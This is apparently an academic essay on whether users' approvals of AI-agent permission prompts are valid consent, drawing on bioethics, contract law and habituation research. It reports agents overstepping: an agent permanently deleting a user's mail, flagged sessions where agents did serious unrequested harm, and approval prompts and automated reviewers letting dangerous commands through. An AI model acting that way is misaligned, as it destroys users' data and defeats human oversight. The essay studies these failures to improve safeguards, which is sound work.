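Chomanski and Lauwaert use an example from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A committed Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, tells his doctor to do everything possible for him but not to tell him whether this will involve a transfusion. The doctor does not seem obliged to tell him anyway, and the patient could hardly complain of assault later. Suppose instead that the patient says how important his faith is but has no idea that the surgery is likely to involve a transfusion. His consent looks doubtful, although he knows no less than the man who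 asked not to be told. Chomanski and Lauwaert conclude that a decision to remain ignorant can make uninformed consent valid.

Chomanski and Lauwaert apply this to a visitor to the European Parliament's website, whom they call Ignoramus. A notice asks him to accept or refuse analytics cookies, which record how people use the site, and links to the full policies. He clicks "accept" without opening them. Because the policies were one click away, they interpret his choice as exercising the right not to know. They think typical internet users behave in much the same way.

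Part of their case is that becoming informed takes time and effort. They cite an estimate, already over a decade old, that reading every privacy policy would use up more than $780 billion worth of people's productive time. People join rugby teams without studying the injury statistics and take vitamins without reading the leaflet closely, and nobody thinks they are unreasonable. Whether a decision was reasonable depends partly on how much time and effort it would have taken to learn more.

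John Harris and Kirsty Keywood object that a person who lacks crucial information cannot govern her own life, so she can't appeal to autonomy to defend her ignorance. Chomanski and Lauwaert cite surveys in reply. In one by the economist Caleb Fuller, 89 percent of respondents knew that Google collects personal information about its users, and 81 percent knew that it does so to target advertisements. Many overestimated the number of ways Google uses the data. But in a Pew survey that Solove cites, about half of the respondents misunderstood what a privacy policy promises. Perhaps people know roughly what companies collect but not what protection they have. The reply is even weaker for AI agents, because few people have years of experience with software that can delete their mail on its own.

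Chomanski and Lauwaert say only that fairly requested consent is presumptively valid when users haven't read the terms. They allow that other considerations, such as the need to protect other people from serious harm, can override the right not to know. They don't answer critics who think online consent fails because users have no real alternative, and they don't defend companies for writing policies that are long and hard to follow.

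Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument gives the company little support in Dana's case. She probably read all five words of the prompt, and she couldn't choose to ignore information that nobody had offered her and that she didn't know existed. But suppose the prompt had included a link labelled "What this lets the agent do", which explained that deletions were permanent, and Dana hadn't opened it. Chomanski and Lauwaert would then presume her approval valid. Millum and Bromwich would still ask what she had taken "delete" to mean, and Miller and Wertheimer would ask whether it was fair to put such a serious fact behind a link.

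### Blanket assent in contract law

Lawyers faced a version of this problem long before the internet, because customers rarely read printed forms either. Karl Llewellyn, the American legal scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, addressed it in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties bargained over and to the broad type of transaction. She gives a "blanket assent" to the other terms, even if she hasn't read them, provided they are "not unreasonable or indecent" and don't undercut the bargain she knew about.

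American courts have since worked out when a click counts as assent. In the leading case, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people clicked a button to download a free program. The page mentioned licence terms, which included a duty to take disputes to arbitration, but users had to scroll past the button to see this. A federal appeals court in New York refused to hold them to the terms because a reasonably prudent user would not have known that the terms existed. Courts following this approach look for reasonably conspicuous notice and an unambiguous sign of agreement, not for evidence that the customer read the terms.

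Careless designs can still fail the test. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a federal appeals court in California held, by two votes to one, that a woman who had signed up online for a trial of a fitness-class subscription had not agreed to arbitrate. One screen had a notice that users agreed to the terms by signing up, but its button read "Continue".

Under this test, Dana would have trouble denying that she agreed, because the prompt put the request in front of her and the button read "Allow". But notice settles only whether she agreed to something, and Llewellyn's limit on unreasonable terms would still apply. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, similarly excludes a standard term if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the agreement had she known it contained that term. A lawyer for Dana could argue by analogy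 that someone who wants her mailbox tidied would not knowingly let a program permanently delete her emails.

Blanket assent is closest to the fair transaction model, since both excuse the customer from reading and hold the company responsible for what it asks. Blanket assent is vulnerable to Radin's complaint that courts treat notice as agreement. Courts have a practical reason to do this, because they can examine a screen years later but can't find out what the customer was thinking. That is a reason to have a workable legal rule, but it doesn't show that the customer gave moral permission.

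### Choosing not to know and being worn down

Chomanski and Lauwaert infer that users exercise the right not to know partly from how users behave, writing that they "certainly act as if they do". But a user who has decided the details aren't worth her time acts exactly like one who is clicking through her fortieth prompt of the afternoon, even though only the first has made a decision about the information.

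The Jehovah's Witness knew what kind of fact he was refusing to hear. In another version of the case, his doctors leave him a sealed envelope, and he knows what it describes when he decides not to open it. But someone who has stopped noticing prompts may not have registered that this one concerned her bank account and not a test file. Chomanski and Lauwaert's own examples of reasonable ignorance are choices that no "irresistible outside forces" dictate. Tiredness is hardly irresistible, but a user who misses a prompt because she is tired hasn't decided to ignore it.

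The source of the tiredness also matters. Dougherty describes a physician who gives a patient a sedative to relieve anxiety, knowing that it also makes people think less clearly and worry less about risk. While sedated, the patient agrees to an operation. His consent is invalid because the physician who relies on it also weakened his ability to give it, even if the physician didn't plan to. A company is in a similar position if it sends a user dozens of trivial prompts, knowing that they dull her attention, and then relies on her approval of a serious one. This is so even if it sent every prompt for safety. The comparison is imperfect because the user, unlike the sedated patient, can take a break, but it suggests that the company should not treat her inattention as simply her own choice.

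If reading every policy would take hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of time, users are sensible not to read them. That doesn't show the companies asked fairly, because the companies wrote the policies. Dawn is a better example of chosen ignorance, since her form was short and clear and she had time to read it. Dana may have clicked after two seconds because she chose to remain ignorant or because reading would have taken too long, and no one could tell which from a log of her click.

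### Asking when hardly anyone reads

Jansen notes a difficulty for the idea that a fair opportunity is enough. A research volunteer who resembles Ellen might have had every chance to learn about the trial, not want to, and be willing to take part. It seems plausible that a researcher who knows she is uninformed should not enrol her. The demanding view explains this easily, but the fair opportunity view does not, because she had her opportunity to learn about the trial.

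Designers of permission prompts are seldom in quite that researcher's position, because they may know that most users don't read the prompts but not whether a particular user did. Miller and Wertheimer would add that responsibility for other people's understanding must have reasonable limits. A company can't interview every user to check their understanding of a request as minor as archiving a newsletter, and a user who ignores a clear, well-timed warning about something serious has had a fair chance to learn what she is approving.

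Still, a designer who knows how people behave can change the prompt for everyone at once. Millum and Bromwich (2021) argue that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep using methods they know don't inform people when better ones are available. They compare this to a researcher explaining a study's risks in English to a volunteer she knows speaks only Spanish. She says everything she should, but she still controls what the volunteer gets to consider. They also complain that many medical consent forms look like online terms and conditions, which people have learned to accept with barely a glance, so the format suggests that reading isn't expected.

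Dougherty's principle helps determine when this invalidates an approval. Someone who has a duty to help another person decide well cannot rely on her choice if a breach of that duty explains why she made it. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site is injured. Whether the officials can rely on his choice depends on what they did beforehand, including whether they publicised the danger.

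A request is therefore not unfair merely because the designer knows that few people read. It is unfair only if the company had a duty to do better and its failure explains the approval. Neither condition is likely to hold for archiving newsletters, since nearly everyone would agree anyway. Permanent deletion plausibly meets both, because the company could have stated the important fact in one more word or made the deletions recoverable, and Dana says she would have saved her letters had she known. If she would have clicked regardless, she would have the lesser complaint that the company was careless about whether she knew.

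On Millum and Bromwich's account, an asker can control a decision illegitimately only by using what she knows. The awkward consequence is that a company that never studied how people respond to its prompts would seem to have a better claim to valid approvals than one that did the research and learned that nobody reads them. They face the same problem with a researcher who hasn't kept up with the journals and so fails to mention a well-known risk. They answer that the consent can be valid even though the researcher has breached a separate professional duty to know her field. Applied to software, this answer would mean that Dana's approval would be valid even if the company hadn't bothered to find out whether people read its prompts, though she could still complain about its negligence.

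## The view that approval is the wrong safeguard

Several legal scholars and ethicists think people face too many decisions, and know too little about what they are deciding, for approval to protect them. They doubt it would be enough for Dana to understand more before she clicks, as holders of the demanding view want, or for the company to make a fairer request, as defenders of fair requests want. If these critics are right, protecting Dana's letters required a limit on what the agent could do, or on what the company could ask her to allow.

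### Why disclosure fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) studied laws that require businesses and professionals to give people standard information before a decision. These laws apply to pawnshops and dog breeders as well as doctors and lenders. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred of them in just three American states and, after reviewing research on the results, concluded that the method generally fails. It works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, businesses present them properly, and people read, understand and use them.

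Clearer writing solves only part of the problem. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, describes a mortgage form that an American consumer agency redesigned and tested, with good results in the laboratory. But that form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing a real mortgage. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker uses without considering the others. Permission prompts probably compete for attention in the same way, since whoever writes a calendar prompt has little reason to consider how many prompts the user has already seen from her mail program and browser.

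Asking less often, as with an "always allow" button, has its own drawback. Solove recounts that an American law once required people's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed a single consent to cover two years of viewing. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people asked about one video are more likely to think about it, whereas a blanket consent may cover videos they would rather keep private.

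Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information can be useful. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the grades seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to clean up. A warning that deletions are permanent is about as simple as a hygiene grade, so it might have worked on Dana. But they worry that simple notices rarely stay simple, because someone adds another line after each new problem.

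They also argue that disclosure can weaken other protections. American courts may strike down an oppressive contract term, but often only if the company hid it. A company that handed over the required form can answer that it hid nothing, even if the customer never read the form.

### Disclosure as an excuse

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, the bioethicists Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) similarly argue that a hospital must establish that a medical AI tool is safe, effective and equitable before it considers whose consent to seek. They apply this to a chatbot that screens patients for depression and to software that searches medical records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient can reasonably choose whether to talk to the chatbot, but the sepsis software is part of how the hospital runs, and neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out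 of it.

The legal scholar Cohen observes that a doctor's duty to disclose the use of AI is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting its recommendation. That makes sense as a rule about information, since any reasonable patient would want to know. But if the doctor has credible reason to think the tool is faulty, the patient's agreement doesn't make using it acceptable.

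Suppose the company behind Dana's agent knows that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong messages, and adds "The agent may make mistakes" to the prompt. On the fair transaction model, this honest warning would count in the company's favour. Spector-Bagdady and London's argument suggests that the company should instead have fixed the agent or withheld the power to delete, because the company can test the agent and Dana cannot. The argument is weaker for a programmer who knowingly tries an unfinished agent on spare copies of her files, because she can judge the risk and has limited what she could lose.

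### Consent as an exception to other rules

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, explain why consent works better in hospitals than online. They follow the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who regard consent as a limited waiver of existing rights and expectations. A person who joins a trial of one new drug has not agreed to take others. The consent form doesn't have to rule them out, because professional standards and the law already do. It only has to describe how the trial departs from what she could otherwise expect.

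Consent can't create these background rules, because it works by making exceptions to them. In medicine, the rules also restrict which exceptions a researcher may request. As Barocas and Nissenbaum point out in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, a protocol with unusual risks must pass an ethical review before any patient sees a form, so the patient's signature "is not the sole gatekeeper of welfare". They complain that with personal data, a click makes almost any practice permissible.

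Dana's five words might have been enough for a human secretary, who would know without being told that tidying doesn't include destroying correspondence or cancelling building work. People don't yet have shared expectations like these about agents, so the prompt has to spell out everything the agent may and may not do. Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument implies that the remedy is to establish those expectations rather than write a longer prompt.

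### Murky consent

Solove's "murky consent", the weak licence that regulators could find invalid, is an attempt to do this through privacy law. A company that relied on it would have four duties:

- to use a method of asking that suits the risk, without trickery
- to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations
- to put the person's interests before its own
- to avoid unreasonable risks to that person or to society

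Solove reasons that if the law is going to pretend people have agreed, it should at least make sure the deal is good for them. He also thinks making consent more explicit can backfire. European law led websites to ask visitors directly about cookies, and many visitors click "accept" only to get rid of the banner. The company then has a record of express consent, which may embolden it to do more with the data. A log full of "Allow" clicks could have the same effect on a company that runs agents.

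If murky consent applied to agents, whether Dana's click authorized the deletion would depend much less on what she pictured when she read "delete". Few people would expect a request to tidy a mailbox to permanently delete 4,000 messages, and moving them to a trash folder would have tidied it just as well. The company therefore took a serious risk with her mail for almost no benefit. A plain warning might change her expectations, but it wouldn't make the risk reasonable, so her approval could still fail to authorize the deletion.

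Solove wrote only about personal data, and one part of his proposal fits agents badly. He wants companies to remain unsure whether a consent will hold up so that they will be cautious. But an agent deletes a message or leaves it alone long before any regulator considers the matter. To help Dana, the duties would have to become limits that the company builds into the agent.

### Limits on what an agent can do

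Programming agents already have some limits of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), Claude Code could by default read the files in its working folder but had to ask before changing anything. This default limited access but produced many prompts. Anthropic later reported that users approved roughly 93 percent of them and paid less attention the more they saw.

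Anthropic then added a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the agent can reach. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent can write files inside its workspace without asking, while the operating system denies it network access by default. The company reported 84 percent fewer prompts as a result. The sandbox contains the damage even if the model makes a bad decision or the user isn't watching.

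OpenAI combines a sandbox with approvals when its own staff use Codex, its programming agent. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026), Codex works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to act outside it, though an automated reviewer now handles some of those requests. The network rules allow expected websites, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can also impose requirements that no user can override, so some acts stay forbidden even if a user clicks "Allow". Solove mentions a similar limit in supermarkets, where shoppers can consent to buying unhealthy food but not tainted food.

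Sandboxes suit programming because much of the work involves files that software can isolate. Email is harder to contain because a sandbox on Dana's computer can't recall a message the agent has already sent to the contractor. A mail agent needs other limits. It could save messages as drafts or hold them for an hour before sending. It could also move unwanted mail to the trash and never request the right to delete it permanently. That last limit alone would have given Dana time to recover the landlord's letters, even if she had clicked "Allow" without reading the request.

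### Five conditions for delegation

*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes five conditions that an arrangement between a user and an agent should meet. It doesn't discuss cases like Dana's, but the conditions apply to hers fairly easily.

| Condition | Mateescu's question | Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Can users decide which activities to delegate, and change their minds? | She had to grant all three powers or none. |
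| Bounded scope | Do clear limits apply, such as spending caps or task boundaries? | Nothing kept the agent to tidying. |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the agent did and why? | A log could have shown her, but only afterwards. |
| Contestability | Can users interrupt, revise or reverse an action? | She could not reverse the deletions. |
| Preserved human capacities | Do users stay involved enough to supervise and judge? | One afternoon's use would hardly affect this. |

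Mateescu doesn't discard approval, since authorization is still on the list, but holds that authorization can't come from passive use or from accepting a platform's general terms. Mateescu also holds that oversight alone can't make up for missing authorization.

The fifth condition is the most unusual. Mateescu worries that people who delegate more and more tasks will gradually lose the ability to supervise them. The main evidence is Gerlich's survey of 666 people, which linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. As Mateescu acknowledges, the survey didn't study delegation to agents. The association also doesn't show that the tools caused the weakness. And many people wouldn't mind losing some skills, such as sorting email.

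Mateescu suggests periodic reviews and "active confirmations" as signs that a system meets this condition. But active confirmations are permission prompts, and a user who approves them out of habit isn't exercising much judgment. Reviewing a log of the week's actions seems more likely to keep her in practice.

### Who chooses the limits

Any fixed limit will suit some people badly. Solove notes that some people gladly trade their data for discounts, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that risky mortgages let some people buy homes they otherwise couldn't. An agent that can only move mail to the trash wouldn't work for someone who shares a computer with an abusive partner and needs certain messages deleted immediately and permanently.

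Someone also has to set the limits. OpenAI can block a website for its engineers because it employs them and owns the systems, but an agent's maker has no such authority over Dana's mailbox. The maker might also choose limits that save it money or trouble. Government could set them instead, but Solove fears that a law that didn't rely on consent would have to micromanage nearly every use of data. He would let companies judge first what is reasonable, with regulators checking their decisions and penalising bad ones.

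A company that removes a prompt also removes the user's chance to refuse. If users approve 93 percent of prompts, they withhold approval from about 7 percent, and some of those may be the ones that mattered. Refusing an action takes less understanding than agreeing to it, so a prompt can be useful for stopping an action even if it is a poor way to get permission. Inside a sandbox, losing the chance to refuse matters little if the agent can do only trivial or recoverable things. It matters more if the user has a private reason to object that no designer could have anticipated.

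Part of the answer is to set limits by default and let users change them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this "channeling", and one of their examples is an employer that pays into a retirement account unless the employee opts out. Claude Code's auto mode is a default of this kind, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains how to change it. A mail agent could move messages to the trash by default and offer permanent deletion as a setting.

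Changing a setting is itself an approval, so it could have the same problem. But a user who goes looking for the setting probably knows what she wants and isn't trying to get past an interruption. That advantage disappears if the agent offers to lift the limit each time the limit stops it. For high-risk choices, Solove recommends measures that slow people down, although he doubts that even these produce real consent.

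A few limits should probably have no override. Solove points out that people may choose a less safe car, or even a motorcycle, but every vehicle must meet minimum safety rules. For agents, a ban on sending the user's passwords to unknown websites would be a good candidate, since hardly anyone would have a reason to lift it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think such prohibitions are sometimes unavoidable, but they don't try to say when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

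Users who can stop an agent or undo its work regain some of the lost power to refuse, since they can reverse actions they object to. This doesn't help with the contractor's email, so there is still a case for a prompt before a serious act that nobody can undo. Users might read that prompt once the trivial ones are gone.

Limits also don't give an agent permission to act, even if they make it harmless. Barocas and Nissenbaum therefore keep a role for consent, and Solove thinks privacy law would be too paternalistic without it. Better limits would have made Dana's two-second click far less harmful, but the company would still have had to ask whether she wanted an agent in her mailbox.

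## Do people notice and understand what they approve?

People were clicking through permission boxes long before AI agents existed, and researchers have counted and timed many of those clicks. Their work on phone permissions and browser warnings shows that almost nobody reads some messages but that people clearly do read others, despite its reputation for proving that nobody reads anything.

### Phone permissions and consent boxes

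In 2011, Android showed users a list of what an app would be able to do before they installed it, and they could either accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied whether people looked at the list. They met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud, without mentioning their interest in security. Of the 24 participants they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew the list existed but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of the participants who knew about the list said they had given up reading it. In an online survey of 308 other Android users, 17.5 percent said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, almost the same share as in the coffee shop.

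Felt and colleagues also asked the survey respondents what particular permissions allowed an app to do. Each respondent got three questions from a pool of eleven, and only 8 of the 302 who answered all three got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. Many mistakes were about the scope of a permission. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card as chose the right answer. Dana made the same kind of mistake about "delete". Respondents who said they had looked at permissions got only 30 percent of the questions right, compared with 19 percent for the rest.

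A fifth of the coffee-shop participants, however, could describe a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which most participants read before installing anything. Agents make that kind of help much harder, because thousands of people may install the same app, but nobody else will see the command Dana's agent is about to run on her mailbox.

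The look of a consent box also affects whether people agree to it. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed a consent request in twelve versions to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most people about what they were agreeing to. Polite wording made people less likely to agree, and so did buttons that presented the choice as voluntary. The more the box resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how quickly people responded and whether they opened the online help. They concluded that people had met so many compulsory licence agreements that they accepted anything that looked like one.

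### How attention fades

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly, starts almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a security warning appeared.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. The participants looked at fewer points on each warning as the week went on. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Because lying in a scanner and viewing 260 images a day is unlike normal work, the researchers also ran a more natural experiment.

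In one study, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. They rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps at the start, but by the end, students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55 percent.

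The students knew which permissions to refuse, so ignorance doesn't explain the drop. In a survey at the end, they still rated their worry about the forbidden permissions at an average of 6 out of 7. A second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, was still rejecting 76 percent at the end. The apps were just as harmless for that group, so learning from experience that they were harmless probably doesn't explain the drop either.

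People may not pay full attention even to a program that seldom interrupts them. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, when people get used to ordinary notifications, they also respond less to security warnings, perhaps even when they can consciously tell the two apart. If Dana's mail agent asks her only one question a week, she might still click as automatically as she does on calendar notifications.

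### Warnings that most people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), however, found that people usually gave up on a page when their browser warned them about malicious software or phishing, in which a site tricks people into handing over passwords. The study used data on more than 25 million real warnings from volunteers' copies of Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past 7 percent of malicious software warnings in Firefox and 23 percent in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the figures were 9 percent in Firefox and 18 percent in Chrome.

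Users were much less likely to heed Chrome's warning that it couldn't verify a site's identity. They dismissed it 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the equivalent warning in Firefox. Part of the gap may come from what each browser counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure left out cases where people would probably have been careful. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site.

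Ignoring an identity warning was often reasonable, because a badly configured but honest site could trigger one. Warnings about malicious software were almost never wrong. People seem to have obeyed the warnings they had good reason to believe, although Akhawe and Felt could not observe their reasons.

Nearly half of the people who dismissed Chrome's identity warning did so within a second and a half, so Dana's two seconds would not have been unusual. People who turned back took longer. Users also dismissed warnings about the most common kind of identity error faster and more often than warnings about rarer kinds, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of fatigue.

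These browser users had little reason to tire of warnings. Chrome installations that showed any identity warnings showed fewer than four each, on average, in about a month. An agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes. A browser warning also means that the software has detected a possible threat and recommends turning back, whereas an agent's prompt usually requests permission for the next step in a job the user gave it. The good record of malware warnings is therefore a reason to think that people would read an agent's prompts if they were rare and usually worth reading, but most of today's prompts are neither.

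### What users of programming agents do

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do. The rejections show that users are quite willing to say no, and Anthropic took the difference as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but users may reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and a plan usually contains more to disagree with than a request to run some tests.

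Many of them had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed any command and another 43 percent whose rules were nearly as broad, such as letting the agent run any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a user who allows Python has allowed most of what an agent could do. The practice was spreading by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

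The 97 percent therefore covers only the prompts that people saw. It leaves out the users who switched prompts off and so gave the agent the most freedom.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Many users may well be clicking by reflex, as Anthropic said such a high approval rate suggests, but the rate is weak evidence of this. If dangerous prompts are rare, very careful and very careless users can have the same approval rate.

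Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and the other 9,990 are harmless. One user refuses every dangerous prompt, along with 2.9 percent of the harmless ones because they seem unnecessary or come at a bad time. Another refuses 3 percent of all prompts at random.

| | Dangerous prompts refused, of 10 | Harmless prompts refused, of 9,990 | Share of all prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
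| Careful user | 10 | about 290 | 97 percent |
| Random user | 0.3 on average | about 300 | 97 percent |

You couldn't tell the careful user, who stops all the harm, from the random user, who stops almost none of it, by their approval rates. More generally, if a share *p* of prompts is dangerous, and a user refuses a share *c* of the dangerous prompts and *f* of the harmless ones, the overall refusal rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and *f* stays the same, refusing all the dangerous prompts instead of none raises the overall refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

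The two users differ in *c*, the catch rate. To measure it, an experimenter has to know which prompts are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. The catch rate means little without *f*, because a user who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but get no work done.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

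The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, testers refused only 6, or about 5 percent, so 110 got past both. The testers would therefore have added little protection as a second check, at least while they were also answering every routine prompt. The programmer Simon Willison found the result easy to believe and agreed that auto mode was the better option, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

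Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate did not change with the length of the session.

Real users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts, according to Anthropic. If the testers were similar, they refused dangerous commands at five or six times their usual rate early in a session, so some of them must have been reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, they refused dangerous commands barely more often than their usual rate. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's users were working on their own projects, and the testers may have refused harmless prompts at a different rate.

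The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53 percent of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. People guarding their own work therefore probably catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would miss more than half.

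Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven reads everything or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. These two problems would need different remedies. The decline from 17 to 5 percent also compares different people, since no tester was measured twice. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show the planted command, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

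Even at their worst, the students in Vance and colleagues' study rejected 55 percent of the dangerous apps, which was far better than the testers did. The students had memorised four things to look for and had been told that looking for them was part of the job. The testers had no such list. People can evidently catch a good deal when they know what to look for, but a programmer's agent can go wrong in more ways than a list of four would cover.

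Anthropic also gathered less direct evidence from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to such analysis, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was. Anthropic was also testing its own product before making it the default. Still, the sessions suggest that the weakness of manual approval isn't limited to paid testers.

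### Why people stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people why they approve, which click counts can't show. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Almost half of the 107 (47.7 percent) believed they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and about a fifth said they approved by default.

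Several interviewees said there were too many requests. One complained that prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike and "after that, I stopped caring". A third said they had three hours to deliver something and no intention of reading any of it. In the survey, 33.6 percent admitted becoming less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

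Others seem to have decided to deal with the risk by some means other than reading what they approved. Some paid less attention because they had confined the agent to a sandbox and didn't expect it to do much damage there. An interviewee who was cautious about deletions also kept backups so that they could recover from mistakes.

About three-quarters of respondents said they were more careful when an agent asked to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible habit, but noticing that a request involves deletion takes some attention, and the interviewees who clicked through familiar prompts were no longer giving them that much. Many respondents would have thought Dana reckless, since almost 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

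These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented. Nearly half of respondents said they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with testers missing six in seven dangerous commands. The two groups and settings differ, but people probably also overrate their own care. That would fit another survey result, that 73 percent of respondents believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, while 62.6 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

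Reading a prompt carefully doesn't always help, either. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that the user's review, or lack of it, played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports show some of the ways approvals fail, but not how often.

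One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains, so a user can't tell from the command alone what it will do. A request to build a project can be just as opaque, because a malicious component in the project might copy the user's passwords during the build. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so a tester who read them had a good chance of seeing the problem. People would presumably catch even fewer commands whose effects aren't visible in the prompt.

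### What the findings mean for the three views

On the demanding view, few of the testers who approved a dangerous command authorized it. Some may have understood the command and approved it because nothing of theirs was at risk, but this probably wasn't true of most of the 910. The view is less convincing for the thousands of harmless prompts that people approve without looking. Perhaps these users are giving the agent a general authorization to get on with the job. Faden and Beauchamp would accept that only from someone who understood and intended it.

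The practitioners who relied on a sandbox come fairly close to this, since they have some idea of the worst that could happen and have decided to accept it. So on the demanding view, one deliberate standing permission may count for more than a hundred separate clicks. Not every standing permission would, though. A user who lets an agent run anything in Python to save time, without realizing that this includes deleting her files, has made the same mistake as Dana, but in a settings file.

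Defenders of fair requests hold that an inattentive approval can still be valid. The students in Vance and colleagues' study are a good test of this view because their warnings were short and infrequent, and they knew exactly what to refuse. If one of them had let a real app delete her photos, her approval would probably be valid under the fair transaction model. But she would not have been exercising a right not to know, as Chomanski and Lauwaert say of people who ignore privacy policies. She knew the rule and still thought the permission alarming, but had stopped looking at the warnings.

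An agent's prompts are harder to defend as fair when there are dozens of them, as the comparison with Dougherty's sedated patient suggested. Anthropic now has evidence that users' attention may almost disappear after 50 prompts, and its competitors have it too because Anthropic published it. A company that still relies on the fifty-first click for something serious can't plausibly say it thought the user was paying attention. Even an attentive user has no fair chance to find out what she is approving when the prompt shows only an opaque command such as `python3 setup.py`.

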